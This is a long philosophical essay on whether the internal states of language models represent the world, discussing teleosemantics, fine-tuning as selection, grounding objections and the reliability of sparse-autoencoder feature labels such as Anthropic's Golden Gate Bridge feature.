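In the standard example, cells in a frog's eye fire when a fly crosses its view, and the frog shoots out its tongue. The cells also fire when someone flicks a small metal pellet past, and the frog strikes at that too. The second strike looks like a mistake, and a theory of content should explain why. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, says that every representation has truth conditions, meaning that some possible situations make it true and the rest do not. If the frog's state represents a fly, it should be false when a pellet causes it.

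Information alone does not explain this. Suppose that in any second there is a 1% chance that a fly passes and a 0.1% chance that a pellet does, never both, and that the cells fire whenever either passes and at no other time. When they fire, the probability of a fly is about 91% and the probability of a pellet about 9%. Goldstein and Levinstein give the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition of information in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a 2026 survey of theories of representation. On this definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if the state makes it certain, given suitable background conditions. The firing therefore carries only the information that there is a fly or a pellet, which is true whenever the cells fire. A looser definition requires only that the state raise the probability, but the firing raises the probability of a fly and of a pellet by the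 same factor, about 91. The way the firing is used does not help either, because the tongue strikes at both.

In teleosemantics, a state's function depends on its history. Cells that fired at flies helped past frogs eat, survive and have offspring, which explains why frogs still have such cells. Detecting flies is therefore the cells' function, and they fail at that function when they fire at a pellet. Similarly, the heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts kept animals alive by doing so, and a heart that stops pumping still has that function. Functions of this kind are in some sense normative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Tree rings, by contrast, carry information about a tree's age, but that is not why trees have rings.

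Learning during an animal's life can also give its internal states functions. A state can have the function of tracking something without being right most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that an animal may do well with an alarm that often goes off when no predator is near, because missing one predator does far more harm than many false alarms.

In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was edible, so one could also say that frogs have these cells because the cells detect small dark moving things. On that description, a frog that responds to a pellet makes no mistake, because a pellet is a small dark moving thing. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard theories of content as scientific explanations and think worries about making content fully determinate are misguided. Leaving content indeterminate may be acceptable for frogs, but the dispute over language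 models depends on the same kind of choice, between saying that a model's state is about Paris and saying that it is about what people write about Paris.

### Links through other people's writing

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to connect with something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain, and selection must have kept the state because carrying the information helped the system.

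They argue that text meets the first condition because the people who wrote it live in the world. People who have seen fires write about them, and what they write reflects what fires do. Even word order follows the world to some extent. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's coming, seeing and conquering in the order they happened, and people tend to mention the nearer place first, as in "here and there".

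All of a language model's connections to the world depend on other people, as do many of ours. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts can still be about it because they learned of it from others who had dealt with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a language model as a further link in this chain. They concede in their 2026 blog post that a model's complete dependence on such indirect connections makes it substantially different from an animal.

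The uranium example is a good reply to the objection that indirect links can't count. But as with the latitude of Paris, the text carries information about both the thing and people's descriptions of it, so which of the two a model's internal states have the job of tracking must depend mostly on the second condition, selection.

### Selection by raters

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next piece of text, from the ultimate functions that prediction may serve. Similarly, a heart's proximate function might be to contract, and its ultimate function to move blood around the body. They think fine-tuning provides the clearest case of an ultimate function that involves the world, because developers tell raters to prefer accurate answers.

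In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, developers train a second network to predict which answers people prefer, and further training adjusts the model so that its answers score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the second network. For each question there is a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, and training makes the following loss as small as possible:

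−log σ(β[r(a) − r(b)]), where r(y) = log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability the model now gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability it gave before this training, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the rater prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney". At the start r is 0 for both answers, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "Canberra" and halves that of "Sydney", r(a) − r(b) is log 4, and with β set to 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

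Suppose an internal state of the model carries information about which city is the capital and helps to cause this change. Training will strengthen the weights that produce and use the state. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the state then persists because it carries that information, so carrying it is the state's function. If the state later leads the model to answer "Sydney", it fails at the function that training gave it. A model that often makes things up can still have states whose function is to track facts.

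The formula has no term for facts about Australia. Those facts affect training only through the choice of which answer counts as a, so a rater who wrongly preferred "Sydney" would strengthen whatever led to "Sydney" in the same way.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure. He argued that pre-training accounts for most of what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether their states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content has little to do with how impressive the system is. Simple animals have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive output without having any. This reply seems right, but limited.

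It is harder to tell which states fine-tuning selects. Pre-training gives the model some pattern of activation for Canberra before any rater sees an answer. Fine-tuning might strengthen that pattern's influence, or it might mainly change the tone and format of answers and leave the pattern unchanged. If the pattern survives only because fine-tuning didn't affect it, its accuracy does not explain its survival. Researchers could compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and test whether removing the pattern lowers the ratings of the model's answers.

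Coelho Mollo and Millière also limit their claim to subjects on which fine-tuning has emphasised accuracy. A model's state for Canberra might then be about Canberra, while its state for a village that no rater asked about is not about that village. They could avoid this odd result by assigning the function of tracking the world to a general mechanism for recalling facts, which raters test on cities but also handles villages. They would then need evidence that models have such a mechanism.

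Because functions come from history, two identical models can differ in content. In a 2025 version of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a fine-tuned model. It would give the same answers, but they hold that its states would not be about anything. If another model happened to reach the same weights through pre-training alone, its states would lack any content the fine-tuned model gained from fine-tuning. Philosophers have long discussed a similar case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create a duplicate of a person. Many accept that the duplicate's thoughts would at first be about nothing.

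All three networks would respond identically to every probe and intervention, so on this account no experiment on activations can by itself show what a state is about. Researchers also need to know how the model was trained, and companies publish few details about that.

### Selection by prediction alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière's more tentative claim, that pre-training alone can sometimes establish such functions, rests on their argument about capacity, with Othello-GPT as the main example. Goldstein and Levinstein describe another example, a 2024 study by Shai and colleagues. The networks were trained on sequences from a process that moves between hidden states and produces a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on its current state. Someone who sees only the symbols can work out how probable each hidden state is, but usually not which one the process is in. The trained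 networks' activations formed a geometric arrangement that matched these probabilities. They also carried information about symbols beyond the next one, although training had scored only predictions of the next one.

This is good evidence that training for prediction favours states that track whatever process produces the data. But people produce ordinary text, and a city affects what they write only through what they believe about it and choose to say. Where writers are mistaken about Paris, a network that tracks their beliefs will predict their sentences better than one that tracks the city. Such cases would distinguish a state about the world from a state about people's descriptions of it, and in them training for prediction favours the state about descriptions. Records of legal games contain no such cases, so the argument works better for games.

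Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a prompt can, to some extent, select among a model's activations. When Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 colour names with their codes, whether it got the next case right depended on facts about colours. A 2024 study by von Oswald and colleagues found that transformers trained to predict sequences can carry out something like a training procedure within a single run, so the examples in a prompt might favour some activations over others. However, the weights stay the same and nobody corrects the model during the run. It's a stretch to compare this with evolution or fine-tuning, where success affects which traits or weights are kept.

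### What the vector for "Paris" could be about

Teleosemantics does not by itself imply that a model's states are about the city rather than the text. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a version of the theory to the fixed lists of numbers that simple language systems assign to words, and argues that these lists describe facts about the contexts in which the words appear. According to Umeå University's abstract for a talk with the same title, Mallory started with Word2Vec.

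Word2Vec gives each word a vector v, and a second vector u for when it appears as another word's neighbour. In one version, the training procedure presents pairs of words, half from real text and half put together at random, and the system has to tell which are real. It estimates the probability that a pair is real as σ(v · u), where v · u multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If p is a pair's share of the real pairs and q its share of the random ones, the best possible estimate is p/(p + q), which means that

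v · u = log(p/q)

Suppose "Seine" appears near "Paris" 50 times as often as it would by chance. The vectors for the two words should then multiply to log 50, about 3.9. If "kangaroo" appears near "Paris" half as often as it would by chance, the result should be about −0.7. The vector for "Paris" can therefore be wrong, but the standard for correctness is how people use words. If it gave 5 for "Seine", further training would push the number down.

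In Mallory's version of teleosemantics, the content of a representation depends on its consumer, the mechanism that uses it. A honeybee's dance, for example, is about where the nectar is, because other bees use the dance to fly there and succeed only if the nectar is in that place. Word2Vec's vectors are used to predict which words occur together, and whether the predictions succeed depends on which words do occur together. So the theory could be right, and the vector for "Paris" could have intrinsic content and be capable of error, without that content being about the city.

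Mallory also argues that these vectors are "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Ruth Millikan's term for states that both describe how things are and direct what to do about it, as the bee's dance does. Changes from one vector to another also correspond to changes in what they represent, as Millikan requires of representations that work like maps. Williams worried that a model's structural match with the world might be a by-product of a match with text. In Mallory's account of word vectors, the match that has a function is the match with text.

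A large language model is less clearly limited to facts about words. Goldstein and Levinstein report that a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues found the same internal features active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, with separate parts of the network producing the output in each language. A state that responds to descriptions of the city in any of these languages isn't about the neighbours of one English word, though it could still be about what people write in any language.

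An invented example shows how the options differ. Suppose researchers can decode the number of bridges over the Seine in Paris from the state that a fine-tuned model computes when it reads "Paris". Suppose also that the true number is 37, that most texts give it as 35, and that the raters rely on a guidebook that gives it as 36.

| What the state is about | Correct number | Training that favours this number |
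|---|---|---|
| What people write about Paris | 35 | Pre-training |
| What raters accept about Paris | 36 | Fine-tuning with the guidebook |
| The city of Paris | 37 | Fine-tuning with raters who check the bridges |

If the state encodes 36, it is correct on the second reading and mistaken on the other two. Fine-tuning gives some reason to reject the first reading, because it can move the model from a common error towards what raters know. It gives much less reason to prefer the third reading to the second.

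One natural reason to say that the frog's cells are for detecting food, and not small dark things in general, is that selection treated the two differently. Frogs that ate flies survived, while frogs that swallowed pellets would have starved. But fine-tuning rewards a false answer that raters accept as much as a true one. The same test therefore favours saying that the model's states are for getting answers accepted by raters, not for tracking the truth.

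Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply by considering a longer stretch of history. Users complain about false answers, and developers may respond by giving raters better sources or by training the model again. Truth would then have its own effect on which states survive, as food does for frogs. The size of that effect depends on how a company corrects its models, and it probably varies by subject, since errors about medicines are more likely to be noticed than errors about bridges.

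### Whether the model borrows its contact with the world

In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) raises a broader objection based on the raters' role. Cojocariu accepts that training is a genuine process of selection, but questions what it selects for. A frog that misidentifies flies goes hungry, so it bears the consequences of its own errors. In fine-tuning, the raters have the contact with the world and training selects the model for agreeing with them, so Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world depends on theirs.

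Cojocariu also distinguishes having a cause from being coupled to it. The frog's cells are coupled to the fly because they stop firing when it leaves. Fires are among the remote causes of a language model's weights, but nothing in the weights responds to any particular fire. If settlers took an Earth-trained model to Mars, "outside" would soon suggest a deadly vacuum to them, but the model would keep recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trained it on the settlers' writing.

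The Mars example shows that a model's states do not change with their surroundings, but they can still be about something. If Lisbon flooded after the settlers left, their memories of its streets would stay the same and would still be about Lisbon. Cojocariu calls the model "a map of Earth carried to Mars", and such a map is still a map of Earth even though it is useless on Mars.

The disagreement about learning from other people is harder to settle. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare a model to someone who has only heard of uranium. Cojocariu argues that this person has already seen and handled many other things, and that what they hear about uranium builds on that experience. A child reaches for cats before learning the word "cat", so the word attaches to an existing connection. A model trained on text has no such experience for its words to attach to. Both sides agree that the chain of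 people passing on a word must include someone who has dealt with what it refers to, but they disagree about whether every system that uses the word must have had some direct contact with the world.

A more sweeping part of the argument is less persuasive. Cojocariu holds that any condition a philosopher proposes for connecting words to the world is only another description in language, which cannot produce the connection. But a description of digestion cannot digest anything either, and we can still use it to tell which animals digest. Lewis's reply to Putnam, that causal links connect words to the world and a theory about those links does not, applies here too. Cojocariu adds that no test conducted in language could tell a system in contact with the world from one that had mastered the traces such contact leaves in text. That is a fair point about tests of a model's answers, but it does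 not apply to an account based on history, which treats even two identical networks as different when their training differed.

Cojocariu's objection has much less force when training responds directly to what happens in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robots, such as those running Google's Gemini Robotics, whose developers train a single model on images, language, bodily states and movements. Training keeps some of the model's internal states because they help the robot choose actions that bring about a certain result. An error such as mistaking a shadow for a cup then hurts the robot's performance, whatever a rater believes.

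Sensors or a robot body would not be enough by themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to SayCan, a robot in which a language model turns a request into a sequence of simple actions. The language model got no further training on whether those actions worked, so the robot's body did not contribute to the content of the model's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière also doubt that CLIP's states are about the things in its pictures, because its training rewarded only matching pictures with captions. Cojocariu agrees that adding a camera would not be enough, but argues that this is because experience has to come one encounter at a time to a creature with something at stake.

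### Explanations without content

The replies so far assume that a model's states are about something and dispute what it is. Krakauer and Ramsey's reply, described earlier for brains, is that describing states as causal mediators explains just as much without mentioning content. According to Sprevak and Fallon, they want a higher standard of evidence, which would depend, for instance, on how higher-level operations in the system "consume" the state.

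The thought experiment about the network with lucky weights strengthens this reply. If the network gives the same answers as the fine-tuned model while its states are about nothing, content cannot be the cause of their behavior. A defender of content has to give it a different role. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, content explains why training left the model with a state like this and determines which of the model's outputs count as errors. A description of causal mediators does neither. It establishes that changing the pattern for Canberra changes the answer, but not whether the new answer is a mistake.

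Engineers may not need content for this purpose. They can call "Sydney" a mistake because Sydney is not the capital, whatever the model's states are about. Attributing content is justified only if it adds information about the state itself, for example that the state was accurate and a later step in the network used it incorrectly. Researchers would need to find a case like that and show that distinguishing it from a case where the state was inaccurate predicts which repair will work. Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella test, which checks whether editing one state affects many different decisions, is close to the kind of evidence that Krakauer and Ramsey ask for.

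Another way to explain a model's answers without appealing to content is by its sensitivity to statistics. On this view, the model answers "Paris" only because "Paris" often follows "the capital of France is" in its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the statistics of text strongly shape what models do, and cite 2024 work by McCoy and colleagues that shows this. They reply that a model can track facts by being sensitive to statistics, since the facts help to produce the statistics.

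The two explanations are compatible but not always equally good. If a model repeats a popular falsehood, the statistics, not the facts, explain its answer. If fine-tuning has taught it to reject the falsehood, word frequencies in its pre-training text no longer explain its answer, and the explanation has to include the raters and what they knew.

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, raised the opposite worry, that their account attributes content to too many things. Engineers who tune the controllers that keep machines steady also keep whatever settings work. By the same reasoning, a controller's internal states would be about temperature or speed. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, since they claim only that some states have content, not that the system understands anything. Cells in the brain can represent edges, they say, without knowing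 what an edge is. But we learn less about meaning from a language model meeting this standard if many ordinary machines meet it too.

### Several theories at once, and belief

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have set for representation, so their case does not rely on any single theory. The conditions are that a model's states carry information about the world, affect its behaviour, support reasoning that resembles ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and have gained their ability to carry information through a process of selection.

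Much of Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence appeared in earlier sections, such as the experiments on Othello, places and colours. As evidence about reasoning, they add a 2023 study in which Musker and Pavlick asked GPT-4 whether makeshift objects counted as, for example, mops. Like people, GPT-4 gave more weight to an object's structure and to how someone used it than to why its maker had made it. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a possible sign that GPT-4 uses a causal model of such objects, though they note that Musker and Pavlick did not draw that conclusion.

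Meeting several conditions is better than meeting one, since nobody knows which theory is right. But the theories can assign different contents to the same state. In the example of the bridges, a definition based on information allows all three readings, while a theory of selection favours the first or the second depending on how the model was trained. A theory of structure may not even distinguish a map from its mirror image. So a state could count as a representation under every theory without having the same content under all of them. The evidence also comes from different networks, since the interventions were on Othello-GPT, the colour tests on GPT-3 and the questions about mops on GPT-4. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that the evidence that models represent the world is quite strong, but leave open exactly what in the world the models represent.

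They are more cautious about belief and desire, which also require stable dispositions to act. The way models play games suggests that they may have such dispositions, but Goldstein and Levinstein call the data inconclusive. Andre Curtis-Trudel and Preston Lennon are more sceptical about the representations themselves. In an abstract in the Conference on Philosophy of AI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025), they consider the view that to have a belief is to have an internal representation with the right content, and that language models have beliefs or something close to them. They argue that neither probing nor intervention studies have found such representations in leading models.

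They could be right even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about content. Suppose fine-tuning has given a state the function of tracking how many bridges Paris has, and the state encodes 37. To be a belief that Paris has 37 bridges, the state would also have to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards of coherence and use. Someone who believes it and has crossed 30 of the bridges will conclude there are seven left to cross. If a model answered "37" when asked for the number but planned a walk over "all 35 bridges", the state would have performed its function for one question without working as a belief.

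## Whether researchers' labels for features describe content or project it

The example of the Paris bridges assumed that researchers know which property a state encodes. To train a probe, they choose the property in advance and supply the right answers. Researchers who don't know what to look for can instead split a model's activations into millions of patterns, called features, and then name them one by one. Names such as "Golden Gate Bridge" seem to describe what the features represent, but a sceptic can say that researchers are projecting their own concepts onto patterns of numbers.

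### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A language model seems to represent far more things than there are numbers in one of its activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is possible because networks use directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of such directions, and they interfere little as long as only a few are in use at once.

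A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training sets the weights w, the directions d and the constants b and c so that this loss is as small as possible on average:

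‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The squared part penalises mistakes in rebuilding the activation, and the part multiplied by λ penalises using many features at once. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. It could rebuild the activation exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The penalty would be 7λ for the two features and 5λ for the single one, so training selects the latter, though nothing in the activation itself favours either. Researchers prefer few features because they expect the network's own concepts to be sparse, so they are already making an assumption about the network before they label any features.

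### One feature from activation to label

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the network. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

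One of its features is now called the Golden Gate Bridge feature. To see what it responded to, the researchers listed the 20 texts that activated it most strongly. The published examples all mention the bridge by name, including one about a park next to it and another about someone hurrying to see it before sunset. People wrote the label from examples like these.

The researchers then tested the label "Golden Gate Bridge". Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well the label fitted each of about 1,000 texts on which the feature was active. It judged that the label fitted very well for all the texts that activated the feature strongly. Texts about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions also activated the feature, but more weakly. The feature was active on pictures of the bridge too, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Beckmann and Queloz point out that the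 ratings were needed to rule out broader labels, because a feature that responds whenever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge might be a feature for bridges or for famous landmarks.

The other test was steering. The researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model usually replies that it has none, but this time it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending $10 on the bridge's toll and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

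Templeton and colleagues chose this feature because it is easy to interpret, and they say it and the others they examined alongside it are not meant to be representative.

### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" doesn't fit most of the feature's activations. Reading Anthropic's chart by eye, the post estimates that text about the bridge accounts for less than 10% of them. In the typical case, Claude 3 Opus had rated the text irrelevant to the bridge. The post compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". It also points out that the steering experiment set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, and so tested only the extreme end of its range.

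One reply to the post argues that strong activations should count for more, since removing them does more damage to the model's predictions. For example, if a feature is active 90 times at strength 1 on unrelated text and 10 times at strength 20 on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits 10% of the activations but 69% of their total strength. However, the weak activations still affect the model's output, and the label doesn't explain what they do.

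Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a single neuron in the language model BERT could appear to encode one simple concept, judging by the sentences that activated it most, but that the pattern was not consistent when the sentences came from another dataset. They distinguish directions that match a concept within one dataset from directions that match it everywhere, and recommend repeating such experiments on several datasets. Suppose a neuron responds to lists of proper names. Its top examples will be football teams in a collection of sports news and enzymes in a collection of biology papers, so someone who saw only the sports news would label it "football".

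*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that some neurons may avoid this illusion. The neurons it studies each promote a particular next token, a narrower role, and the examples came from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) tested labels on randomly chosen text instead of a mixture of random text and top examples. Scores were significantly lower than on the mixture, though autoencoder features still did better than the alternatives.

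Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so language models usually write the labels and test them. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives a standard score. One model writes a description from examples and then predicts, for each of M new passages, whether the feature is active. If yₘ is 1 when the feature is active on passage m and 0 when it is not, and ŷₘ is the prediction, the score is the share of correct predictions:

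score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

A score like this drops very little when a label is too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and its label is "famous landmarks". The test uses 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones, three of which happen to mention some other landmark. Predictions based on the label are correct for 97 of the 100 passages. The score would show that the label is wrong only if many more of the random passages mentioned other landmarks.

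### Features that can be named in untrained networks

If labels described what a network had learned, an untrained network should yield few good ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and about 7 billion weights. They tested the models before training, and also versions in which they had replaced every weight with a random number, drawn so that each part of the network kept its original average and spread. As a control, they ran a trained model but replaced the list of numbers representing each token with new random noise every time the token appeared, so the same word never had the same representation twice.

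The researchers trained autoencoders on trained and randomised versions of language models and on a noise control. They took 100 features from each autoencoder and had the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 write the labels. To score a label, they marked words in a passage and asked Llama whether those words activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the scores for the noise control were close to guessing. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was larger in small models.

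Heap and colleagues suggest that language itself may be the cause. Any given word or subject appears in only a small share of texts, so text already has the sparse structure that autoencoders are designed to find, and a random network may largely preserve it. Most of the features they found in random networks responded to only one or a few tokens, which supports this explanation. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, but the scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

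Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They began with artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers made by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known features. The autoencoders were given the true number of features and the true sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common.

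They then used real activations, mainly from Gemma 2, a two-billion-weight Google model, to compare fully trained autoencoders with versions that had parts fixed at random values. In one version, the features' directions could change during training but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points, where 1 means an identical direction. Labels for this version scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. Features in the partly random autoencoders included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which is more abstract than a single token.

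To test causal editing, the researchers changed features on a word such as "Paris" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others unchanged. The table lists this score and the share of variation that the autoencoders reproduced, with one column for each of two autoencoder designs.

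| Autoencoder | Variation reproduced | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Pattern of activity fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders on every standard measure. This seems too strong, because the close matches on these two measures come from the version whose directions could move. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 allows a lot of learning. The versions with parts fixed at random did clearly worse at editing.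 An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5 by definition, so a score of 0.57 is close to no effect.

The result for labels holds up better, since even the version with a random pattern of activity had label scores above 0.7 for about 30% of its features. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will line up with a topic by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

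*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a way to test the scores on artificial data with about 16,000 known features. The test compares 35 trained autoencoders, deliberately damaged ones, and a "perfect oracle" built from the true features. A trustworthy score should rank the oracle highest and the damaged autoencoders lowest.

### How a label can turn out to be wrong

These results show that a good label score is weak evidence that a network has learned the concept in the label. They don't show that labels are arbitrary, because researchers can also test a label by amplifying the feature. If a feature represented famous landmarks in general, amplifying it should also make the model mention the Eiffel Tower, but Anthropic's altered model kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge. This test doesn't work on an untrained network, whose output is nonsense before and after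 the edit.

Researchers can also test a label by removing the feature, which avoids setting it to extreme values. One reply to the forum post reports that Anthropic did this with a feature for errors in code. With the feature off, the model read faulty code and predicted the output that correct code would have given. Researchers also correct labels, as when those studying an Othello-playing model replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". Experiments could not favour one label over another if labels were only projections.

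So a label can be right or wrong about which inputs activate a feature and about what the feature does to the output. But this is not enough to make the feature about the bridge. As with the latitude of Paris, an intervention would have the same effect whether the feature stood for the bridge or for people's descriptions of it. The feature also responds to pictures, so the label "the words 'Golden Gate Bridge'" is too narrow, but "descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge" still fits. People who write labels understand the texts, so they naturally name what the texts are about. This step from the texts to the bridge is the most open to the charge of projection, and no label score tests it, because every test example is a text or a picture.

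The steered model called itself a bridge, which looks like a misuse of the concept. Beckmann and Queloz note that philosophers disagree about what makes such a use a mistake. Some think it is enough that other people can judge the use correct or incorrect, as they already can with a chatbot's answers. Others think the inner state must have the function of representing the bridge, so that it is an error when anything else activates it. On the second view, the label describes content only if something gives the feature that function.

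### Functions that come from use

Training is one candidate, but *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy conference, argues that training history is the wrong place to look. "Etiological" functions are functions a thing has because of its history, like the function of a frog's fly-detecting cells. The abstract points out that AI systems are artefacts that people make and use for their own purposes, and proposes "deployment functions" instead. A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. So a chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions has that function, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next token.

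Nobody designed the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and engineers cannot intend a component to do a job if they don't know that it exists. The abstract answers this difficulty with the example of Roman concrete. It lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that survived the sea. Forming plates was the minerals' function because that was how they contributed to what the Romans wanted. In the same way, a feature has the function of carrying information about the bridge if carrying that information helps the chatbot answer questions.

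This account allows for error. If the feature is active when the text is about the Brooklyn Bridge and the chatbot gives a wrong answer as a result, the feature has failed to perform its function. The abstract's main argument for preferring deployment functions is that interpretability researchers want to predict failures and improve the systems people use now, so they care about what a feature contributes to the present task, which may differ from what training selected it for.

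On this account, a network whose random starting weights happened to match those of a fine-tuned model would gain content as soon as a company put it to use, whereas on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view it would have none. The account also changes the verdict on the bridges of Paris. If the chatbot's purpose is to give true answers, "36" is a mistake when the city has 37 bridges, even if every rater accepted 36. But this shows only that the chatbot is mistaken. Its internal state might contribute to true answers by tracking the city or by tracking what informed people believe, since the two usually agree. The phrase "by carrying information about" doesn't specify which.

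Deployment functions depend on people's purposes, so a sceptic who wants intrinsic content, as Harnad did, can call any content these functions provide derived. That content would be less arbitrary than a timetable's, because the network's workings would determine which component did the job, and researchers could discover that they had labelled the wrong one. But a feature's content could change if someone deployed the model for a different purpose. In Anthropic's 24-hour demonstration, for example, the purpose was to let people see a model obsessed with a bridge, and the output "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" served that purpose well.

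### Links that inspection cannot show

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that theories of content for AI systems should be externalist. Semantic externalism is the view that what a word or state refers to depends on its history and surroundings, not only on what is inside the speaker. They think current versions are too closely tied to human beings, and they try to generalise them.

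Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, so her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie asks why that number is an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the whole network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. It explains that the program learned from millions of old cases scored by human assessors, and that with other training data the same program might have learned to predict people's favourite films. Then it lets her watch her own data pass through the network. When she points to a neuron that has produced the number 13,483 and asks what it means, the bank says that it doesn't mean anything by itself.

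Sparse autoencoders would give the bank a better answer about the middle of the network than it had in the story. They might reveal a feature that is active for applicants who often paid late. But they would not settle what the network's states are about. The network receives Lucie's history as a list of about 100,000 whole numbers, one of which is how many people follow her on Twitter. An identical network could receive an identical list in which that number is a count of rainy days. Both networks would have the same activations and autoencoder features, but only the first could have a state about Lucie's followers, because only its number came from counting them.

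If externalism is right, inspecting a network can't settle whether a label describes content or projects it. The connection between the activations and the Golden Gate Bridge would lie outside the activations, so a sceptic can't cite its absence there as proof that the label is a projection. Scores and steering can't confirm the label's claim about content either, since they would come out the same in a network with different connections to the world. Someone who labels a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" relies on knowing where the training text came from. That knowledge may well justify the label, but it doesn't come from the autoencoder.

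SmartCredit raises the problem of the raters again. It learned to agree with human assessors, so its score might be about creditworthiness or about what an assessor would have said, and its causal history connects it to both.

### Several kinds of vehicle, and several meanings of "representation"

An autoencoder can find only one kind of pattern, a direction with a strength. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that a language model probably has several kinds of vehicle for its content, including directions and the distances between activations. Distances can carry content because the attention mechanism multiplies activations together and so uses how close they are. An older type of network that compresses everything it has read into a single list of numbers has no such operation, so relations between its states can't represent anything in this way. Mallory also distinguishes content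 stored in the weights, which stays the same across inputs, from content in the activations.

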